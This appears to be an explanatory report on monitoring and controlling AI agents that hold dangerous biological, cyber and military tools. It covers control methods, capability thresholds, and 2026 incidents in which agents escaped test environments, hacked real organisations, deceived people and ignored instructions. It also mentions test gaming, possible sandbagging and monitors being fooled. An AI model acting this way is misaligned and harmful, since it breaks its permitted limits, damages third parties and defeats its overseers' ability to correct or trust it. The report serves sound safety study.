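# Monitoring and controlling AI agents that hold dangerous tools

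## Why guard against an agent that may be misaligned?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a laboratory program or a supplier's ordering page. Some tools can do serious damage if misused. AI control is a set of safety measures for agents with such tools. Its designers make the unusual assumption that the agent itself may be misaligned, meaning it may pursue aims that its developer and user did not intend, and the measures should work even if it does.

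The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a general-purpose AI model with "scaffolding". This software gives the model a memory and connects it to tools, so that it can plan, act, take in the result and plan again. A tool call is a request that the agent sends to an outside program, service or machine. A person sets the goal, often in a sentence or two of ordinary language, and may see nothing more until the agent finishes.

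Suppose a university laboratory wants an enzyme that removes grease in a cold wash. A researcher gives an agent that goal, a budget and three tools. The agent searches the scientific literature for enzymes that work at low temperatures and plans an experiment to compare several variants. It then gives a protein design program a starting structure and a target temperature, and receives a list of candidate designs with scores. It picks ten and sends a supplier's ordering system the DNA sequences that encode them, the quantity, the delivery address and the account to charge. The order arrives at the laboratory a week later.

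Bengio and colleagues report that research groups have already built scientific agents that review literature, generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data. Developers are also adding chat interfaces to biological and chemical design software so that people without special training can use it. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but the enzyme agent sends its order directly, and a researcher who would have noticed a problem may have had no reason to check it.

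### Misuse, mistake and misalignment

If the parcel held something dangerous that the laboratory should never have received, the order form might look the same whether the cause was misuse, a mistake or misalignment. But the evidence that could have warned the laboratory would differ.

In a case of misuse, a user who wants to cause harm asks for dangerous material, and the agent provides it. Testing the agent for errors would reveal nothing, since it did what it was asked. The relevant evidence is who has access to the agent, what they ask for, and how much more they can do with it than alone. Researchers measure this added help with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI system and without one, for instance with only the internet. Bengio and colleagues note that comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive, and constrained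 by legal and ethical considerations.

A mistake involves no bad intention. The agent might confuse two catalogue numbers or put an invented figure into the order. Bengio and colleagues list a documented case in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to a third-party tool. Mistakes can in principle be counted. If the laboratory gives the agent 300 trial orders and finds no error, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent, because an agent with a 1 per cent error rate would complete 300 orders without error only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This inference holds only if the trial orders resemble real ones and the agent behaves the same way after the trial as during it.

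A misaligned agent may competently pursue something other than what people wanted. The word "misaligned" describes how a system tends to behave and doesn't imply consciousness or malice. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways an agent can become misaligned. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A developer who rewarded enzyme agents for reporting successful experiments could similarly end up with an agent that chooses tests its candidates are sure to pass, or that orders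 material nobody asked for because the material improves its score.

Researchers found the coin agent's fault because they changed the test. This is harder with more capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that these models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and a model that can do this can behave well during tests and badly in real use. Three hundred clean trial orders are then much weaker evidence. Better evidence would come from the model's internal workings or written reasoning, records of what it did when it had a real opportunity to do harm, and tests that it cannot distinguish from real use.

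Some cases fall between the categories. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a website or database that the agent reads, which can turn the agent against its own user. The user intended no harm, and the developer may have trained the model well. A check on the order itself would still apply, which is one advantage of measures that do not depend on knowing the cause.

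### The argument for AI control

Developers cannot verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it uses its capabilities in line with human intentions. If they could, they would have little need for further protection against misalignment. Bengio and colleagues describe alignment as an open scientific problem. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet offer similarly robust assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

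Looking inside the model does not establish whether it is misaligned either. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, explains that a neural network packs many overlapping concepts into the same neurons, so inspecting single neurons can miss what the network as a whole represents. The paper adds that a sufficiently complex network may develop an internal optimising process with its own objective.

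AI control researchers accept that an agent's aims may be wrong and look for ways to keep it from doing harm if they are. Similarly, a bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without accusing either signatory, so that the safety of the money doesn't depend on a judgement of their character.

This reasoning fits an analysis by Bengio and colleagues, in which a severe loss of control would require an AI system with the capabilities to undermine oversight, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Developers have no reliable way to measure the propensity, but people choose the environment. They decide how critical the systems the agent touches are, through which channels it can reach the world, and which actions it is permitted to take. The laboratory's staff may be unable to establish what the enzyme agent is disposed to do, but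 they can check whether it has the password to the ordering account.

How much protection is justified depends on how likely misalignment is to cause serious harm, and experts disagree widely about that likelihood. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others doubt that AI systems will ever have the necessary capabilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Those who expect monitoring to work have a reason to build it and test it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should lead governments to treat it as a security priority. That figure is a threshold for concern, not an estimate. They acknowledged in February 2026 that there was not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control, but agents have since exceeded their authority in several recorded incidents.

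Control is justified in a single laboratory as long as nobody can rule out misalignment and the harm the guard is expected to prevent outweighs its drawbacks. Those drawbacks can be considerable. For example, an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot directly affect the outside world, is much easier to oversee but cannot place an order.

### What the methods are

Bengio and colleagues call the field nascent. Its main methods are trusted monitoring, untrusted monitoring, resampling and auditing. In trusted monitoring, a model that people judge unlikely to work against its overseers checks an agent's actions for signs of harm. This model is usually weaker than the agent. In untrusted monitoring, nobody can make that judgement about the monitoring model, often because it is about as capable as the agent. Resampling means drawing more answers from a model to compare with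 its first. Auditing here means closely examining selected actions or records, not formally reviewing an organisation's compliance.

None of this is settled engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists as a research frontier the monitoring of smarter, untrusted systems by humans working with weaker, relatively trusted ones. This account draws on general scientific assessments, system cards (developers' published reports on how they tested a model), event reporting, detection and inspection theory, studies of human oversight, and biosecurity policy. It does not review the experimental literature on control protocols.

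### Objections and a partial reply

An overseer that is much less capable than the agent may not recognise what it sees. Casper and Mindermann describe techniques meant to close this gap, such as giving the weaker overseer more computing power or having several capable systems debate, but warn that these might not scale to superhuman systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report a broader argument by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that more intelligent beings do not usually stay under the control of less intelligent ones.

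Hinton's argument rests on an analogy with nature, where the weaker party cannot choose the stronger one's tools, read its every request and decide which requests go through. Human overseers can do all of this with an agent, at least at first, but these advantages shrink as they understand less of what the agent is doing. If the design program returned a protein that no biochemist could interpret, the researcher could only refuse all such orders or take them on trust.

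Control may also make people more confident than they should be. Casper and Mindermann point out that when one AI system monitors another, the monitor's own alignment is unverified. Leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and their staff may struggle to understand how that oversight works. Training a system on its monitor's verdicts can make the monitor unreliable, because the system may learn to get favorable verdicts instead of behaving well. Casper and Mindermann also warn against "safetywashing", which means using safety to justify work that does not improve safety overall. Better ways to oversee powerful systems could help a company build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

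One proposed way to avoid relying on an unverified overseer is to use a guardrail that is not itself an agent. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks a safety rule and block the action if that probability was too high. Casper and Mindermann write that certain versions could have quantitative bounds on their error, but this is still a direction for research.

The more general reply to both objections is that control is one layer among several. Casper and Mindermann treat it as one of four areas of work, alongside assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and preparing society for the failures that happen anyway. This reply only partly answers the objection about capability. It supports using control on agents whose actions people and weaker models can still follow, but gives no reason to assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work on a much stronger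 successor. The reply answers the objection about false assurance only if people treat control as one layer in practice, and a laboratory that drops human approval of orders because it has a monitor is replacing one layer with another.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means layering several independent safeguards, so that if one fails another can still prevent the harm. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together substantially reduce the risk of infection.

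For the enzyme agent, the developer might add one layer of defence by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The laboratory can limit the agent's access to what the project needs, use a monitor to check its tool calls, and require a researcher to approve each order. The supplier can screen incoming DNA orders for dangerous sequences, whether a person or an agent sent them. Bengio and colleagues count controls on physical materials as part of defence in depth, even though these controls are entirely outside the AI system.

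These layers protect better against some causes of harm than others. Refusal training works mainly against misuse and protects least against misalignment, because a misaligned agent is one whose training has already gone wrong. A researcher's approval may stop an honest mistake if the mistake is visible in the order. Limits on access and screening by the supplier do not depend on the agent's aims. A laboratory that leaves out control may therefore have several safeguards but very few that would work against a misaligned agent.

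The laboratory cannot judge its protection just by counting safeguards, because safeguards that share a weakness can fail together. Casper and Mindermann describe an approach in which researchers combine several control strategies and try to estimate the probability that the combination succeeds. To do that for the enzyme agent, someone would have to know how often each safeguard misses a harmful order and how often the others miss the same order.

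## Which tools make an agent dangerous?

The enzyme agent's tools carry different risks. An error in its literature search may waste an afternoon of the laboratory's time, while a mistaken order results in a shipment. To judge how dangerous a tool is, the laboratory needs to know what the agent can do with it, what a person must still do, and whether anyone could undo a mistake. The answers differ for design software, laboratory equipment, offensive cyber tools and military systems.

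### Biological and chemical design software

A biological design tool is an AI model that has learned from data such as protein structures and genomes. It can propose new molecules or predict how existing ones will behave, and medical researchers use such tools to look for drugs. The same ability can be used to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for reducing the toxicity of molecules so that it increased toxicity instead.

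Many of these tools are easy to get. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological tools had high misuse potential, based on their capabilities and accessibility. Of that group, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. Another study found safeguards of any kind on only 3 per cent of 375 tools. A laboratory therefore cannot count on the tool to block a dangerous request. Leaving the tool off the agent's list may not prevent access either, since an agent with internet access and enough computing power could download an open one.

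Agents already run some of this software. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, they can use programs for handling genetic data and analyse biological results on their own. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also do well on biological research tasks when they have suitable tools. It is less clear how much this helps a beginner. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much a chat interface improves access to design tools, and they consider the effect on overall risk unclear.

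AI tools can now design whole genomes. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used genome models to compose complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs worked and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. These viruses do not infect humans. The models supplied only sequences, so people still had to build the viruses and test them. Such testing is usually needed because AI-generated designs often fail, and only a laboratory test can identify the ones that work.

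A model that predicted those test results accurately would save much of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of that ability in Astra, a model the company released in September 2026. Each test uses a harmless or low-risk stand-in for dangerous research. In the first, the model receives 5,000 variants of a virus shell that researchers use to deliver genes, and measurements of how well each one assembles. It must predict the results for 1,100 more variants, and it can write and run code and search the web. For each test, the table gives the better of two scores, Astra's and that of a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse requests.

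| What the model had to predict | Best score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-delivery virus assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear next in an evolving bacterial virus and its host's DNA (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

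Astra fell short of the thresholds on all four tests, and on the first it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. A simple method based on an openly available protein model scores 0.288. These results are only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI expects to change the thresholds, which it set after internal discussion and, for three of the tests, a survey of 14 outside experts. It also regards its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model could do with better prompting or more time.

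Predicting results is also a narrower task than designing something. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design mutations, criticises earlier biosecurity tests on similar grounds. Some checked only whether a model had dangerous knowledge, and others let it use tools only at stages that mattered little to the harmful goal. They did not measure whether an agent could repeatedly propose a change, study the result and improve on it. On this view, nobody has yet measured the risk from agents that work this way.

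Mistakes with design software are easy to reverse until the output leaves the laboratory. The laboratory can delete a dangerous design from its own disk, but it cannot recall one that the agent has published, emailed or sent to a supplier.

### Capability thresholds

Developers use such tests to decide how much protection a model needs, and they apply stronger safeguards when it reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing kinds of weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a model would cross CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to make a novel weapon.

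OpenAI's thresholds are similar. A model counts as High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and as Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. The short description of CB-2 has no counterpart to that last condition, which matters most for agents because it would apply even if no expert were involved.

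Both companies place recent models between their two thresholds. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 there in June 2026, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 the same way. It treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

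The company also judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 remained below CB-2. Outside reviewers pointed out that this decision depended on evaluations that need a great deal of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test they knew of dated from May 2026. If each verdict takes weeks of experts' time, developers will struggle to repeat the work properly for every new model.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a High biological rating as a precaution, and noted that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the newer model independently, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats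 from a version without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel.

Low scores could also mean that the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly on them. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this as a general concern in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but does not claim that these particular scores show it. The possibility is hard to dismiss because OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

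### Laboratory equipment and remotely run laboratories

Someone who has a design and good advice still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help with that work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 people also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block some requests.

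For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

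The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes the estimate was imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

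Other results slightly favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

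Participants' poor manual skills were only part of the difficulty. In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

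The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which may make fewer of those errors. It also tested a model as an adviser to a person, and an agent that operates the equipment itself would not need the person's manual skill. But if the agent chose the wrong DNA sequence, better automation would not correct the mistake.

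Some laboratories already accept instructions over the internet and have robots and technicians carry them out. To use one, an agent needs an account, a budget and the ability to write correct instructions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists writing code for a laboratory robot among its tests for agents. Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulation of several weeks of laboratory work. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, design checks on the results, operate instruments, handle samples and recover from its own errors, with no guidance once a run had started. Turner quotes OpenAI's admission that it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result. The simulated facility was advanced and well resourced, so even a strong performance would not show what an agent could do in an ordinary laboratory.

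In a real facility, people still buy and maintain the machines, stock the materials, deal with breakdowns and decide whose experiments to accept. Some companies want people to do less of the experimental work. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, has announced plans for laboratories where AI systems would run complex experiments from start to finish. Inc. Russia reports that he expects researchers to solve the technical problems eventually and sees social and organisational barriers as the main challenge. But some of those barriers are also safeguards, because a technician who slows the work down by asking what a sample is for may also stop something dangerous.

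Whether a laboratory can reverse an agent's mistake depends on what the agent made and where that material has gone. Staff can throw away a failed culture and start again, losing some days and materials. They can also destroy a dangerous sample if they know they have it. But living material that escapes may multiply, and nobody can reliably recover it. The safest times to stop an agent are therefore before the laboratory makes anything and before anything leaves the building.

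### Why a knowledge test is not enough

The best-known evidence that AI models could help make biological weapons comes from a test of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Each of the test's 322 questions describes a laboratory problem and offers several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Experts average 22.1 per cent, so a model can beat nearly all of them and still get many questions wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 per cent.

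Leading models already outperformed most experts on such questions when Hong and colleagues ran their trial, but only four of the 77 people who used the models finished the central tasks. Each test question comes with a clear description of the problem and has the answer among its options. A novice doing the tasks may not notice that something has gone wrong, may describe it badly, or may be unable to carry out the advice.

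A knowledge test can also underestimate an agent. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If a single error ruins the work, the agent will succeed about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Suppose a second agent is just as accurate but notices every error and can repeat a failed step once. If the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, a step fails for good only one time in 400, and this agent will complete the task about 95 per cent of the time (0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95). Both agents would score the same on a test of single steps. The second succeeds more often because of its equipment, since an instrument can show it that a step has failed and a well-stocked laboratory lets it try again.

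A test score can understate even what a model knows, because the model may refuse to answer. Astra scored 63 per cent on another of OpenAI's tests, which covered practical knowledge that people usually gain only in the laboratory. That was below the threshold of 80 per cent, but Astra had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90 per cent. A misaligned agent, or a user who got past the refusals, might be able to use some of the knowledge missing from the first score.

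Tests can also overstate a model's ability. OpenAI retired a test of protein binding partly because early versions of the model had found a clue in the test's software. The model was supposed to pick out the working protein from five candidates without knowing how many worked, but the label on one setting contained the words "single true", and some versions inferred from this that there was only one. A score that depends on such a clue is weak evidence of skill in biology, though it does give some evidence of how agents use what they find in their surroundings.

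To learn what an agent with equipment can do, evaluators have to give it the equipment, or a faithful simulation, and a harmless task about as difficult as the dangerous one. They also need to record where people had to step in. This costs far more than asking a set of questions, which is partly why evaluators still rely so much on questions.

### Offensive cyber tools

An offensive cyber tool finds vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) or builds exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws). Without a laboratory, an agent can write an exploit, run it, read the error message and try again within minutes, so its test results are closer to its real ability than they are in biology.

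In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating for cybersecurity, the first it had given to any model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with suitable tools and access, the model can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. The rating required OpenAI to add safeguards during development as well as before release, because an agent this capable could do damage during testing.

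GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra about two and a half months later. OpenAI tested both models on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model that costs a quarter as much to use, reached 50.5 per cent. Developers therefore cannot assume that only their most expensive models need safeguards.

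OpenAI ran these tests itself, on flaws that were already known. In a harder test set by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. One would have let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. Good defences still help, although many organisations lack them.

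Like OpenAI, Anthropic reports rapid progress. It says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reports.

The effects of such models outside the tests are harder to judge. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI had mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger and had not created new ones. They warned that a rise in recorded attacks might partly reflect better detection. Their assessment predates the models rated Critical. They also noted that outsiders using better scaffolding had reportedly drawn greater cyber abilities from some models than pre-release tests had found.

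People still choose what an agent can connect to by issuing its passwords, deciding whether it can reach the internet, and defining which systems it may test. A company that uses an agent to look for flaws in its own website has good reason to allow offensive techniques there, but not anywhere else. Banning the techniques entirely would hurt defenders, who need to find the same flaws to repair them. OpenAI accepted some of this harm to defenders when it tightened the default restrictions in GPT-6.2. It acknowledged that the restrictions limit some legitimate research, leaving the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

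Some cyber damage is reversible. An organisation with good backups can restore deleted files, and a software maker can repair a flaw. But nobody can make stolen medical records private again, or undo the delays to patients' care when a hospital loses its systems for a day. Speed makes the damage worse, because an agent may reach many machines before anyone reads the first alert.

### Military systems

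Public evidence is thinnest for military agents. Writing about biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues note that data on how states use AI are often classified, and this plausibly applies to military use in general. The developers' thresholds do not fill the gap, because they measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, while an agent in a military system may already have access to a weapon.

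The kind of access an agent has therefore matters more than the label "military". An agent that summarises maintenance records is much like an ordinary office assistant. One that ranks possible targets can influence a decision to kill even if it cannot fire a weapon, especially if the officer who reads the ranking has little time to check it. An agent that can send commands to a weapon takes that officer out of the process.

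People must still decide whether force is lawful and whether it is worth the likely harm to civilians. An agent would not be qualified to decide these questions in the field just because it answered them correctly in a written exam. In the field, its information may be wrong or an enemy may be trying to deceive it. Human control does not guarantee a good decision either. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with an advanced computerised combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

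A commander can withdraw a mistaken plan or call back a drone that has not yet fired. Once a weapon has struck, the deaths are permanent, and the other side may retaliate before anyone knows the strike was a mistake.

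## How often do agents exceed their authority?

Nobody knows how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. An agent exceeds its authority when it does something the people responsible for it have not permitted. The enzyme agent would do so if it ordered from a supplier the laboratory had not approved. To calculate a rate, someone would have to count both these actions and the tasks agents completed without one. The public evidence consists of reported incidents, for which nobody knows the total number of tasks, and safety tests, for which the number of runs is known but the conditions are unusual.

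Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a list of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the list held 59 cases from July 2025 to September 2026, and that the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. The true number of cases is probably higher, because the list includes only cases that somebody noticed and made public.

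### The incidents of 2026

On 19 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

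OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, following a review of billions of runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing a mailbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government's systems had not detected the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why, and criticised OpenAI's delay. His government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

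More is known about the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the offensive cyber skills of several models in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges early warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a channel OpenAI had not provided, and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, on-call staff decided the test could continue. By 4 July the agents had caused an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day and rebuilt the affected service, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

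Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI-assisted detection system spotted the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. According to The Record, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

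Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI began an investigation that traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. It said so publicly a day later. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

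OpenAI quarantined the research model that was mainly responsible and delayed some training of its most advanced models. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack, but it made that estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because the warnings in May and June reached people and the tests still continued.

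The attack prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April, so at least 12 weeks passed before anyone noticed. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that the model put online ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. It published its findings on 30 July.

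Google and Meta have had similar cases. In May, a Gemini model got onto the internet from a misconfigured test environment and broke into three companies' systems, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports.

More cases have emerged since October. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form against instructions, and taken data from a state website without paying for it. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written code to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the code.

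On 20 October, the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents handle an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that do not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents then began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the problem set, for confidential information. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of BleepingComputer's reporting, says that Epoch AI noticed the activity and logged 36,411 requests in three hours to a test address it had set up. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not independently confirm this.

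### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent deceived real people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project, but a maintainer refused it. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

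Ten runs out of 122 is a rate of 8.2 per cent. With so few cases the estimate is rough, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. These limits come from the Wilson formula, which works better than the simplest method when cases are few:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (10/122), n is the number of runs (122), and z is 1.96, the value for 95 per cent confidence.

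The interval is too narrow because the formula assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

The overall rate also depends on which models AISI tested and how many times it ran each one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (20.9 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 (2.9 per cent). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, it might have reported a rate more than twice as high.

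### Why 8.2 per cent is not a deployment rate

AISI's agents worked under conditions that few customers would create. Their task was a very difficult attack, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It did not use a purpose-built monitor to watch the runs in real time. The models are not sold in this configuration.

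Such conditions can greatly change the rate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during a cyber challenge. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot. Anthropic's search found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, a rate almost 2,000 times lower than AISI's. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic looked only for unauthorised access to real systems through the internet, while AISI counted any distinct action outside the test's limits. Anthropic's figure also comes from tests, so it is no better as an estimate for ordinary use.

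The rate in ordinary use may well be far below 8.2 per cent, but customers give agents many more tasks than testers do. If agents exceeded their authority in one task in 100,000, a company whose agents completed a million tasks a day would have ten cases every day. Some of those agents would hold real passwords and budgets.

### How GPT-6 Astra compares with GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI has also studied GPT-6 Astra in simulations. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a minority of cases the model went outside the scope of its task, even when its instructions explicitly stated that scope. Its actions included simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on.

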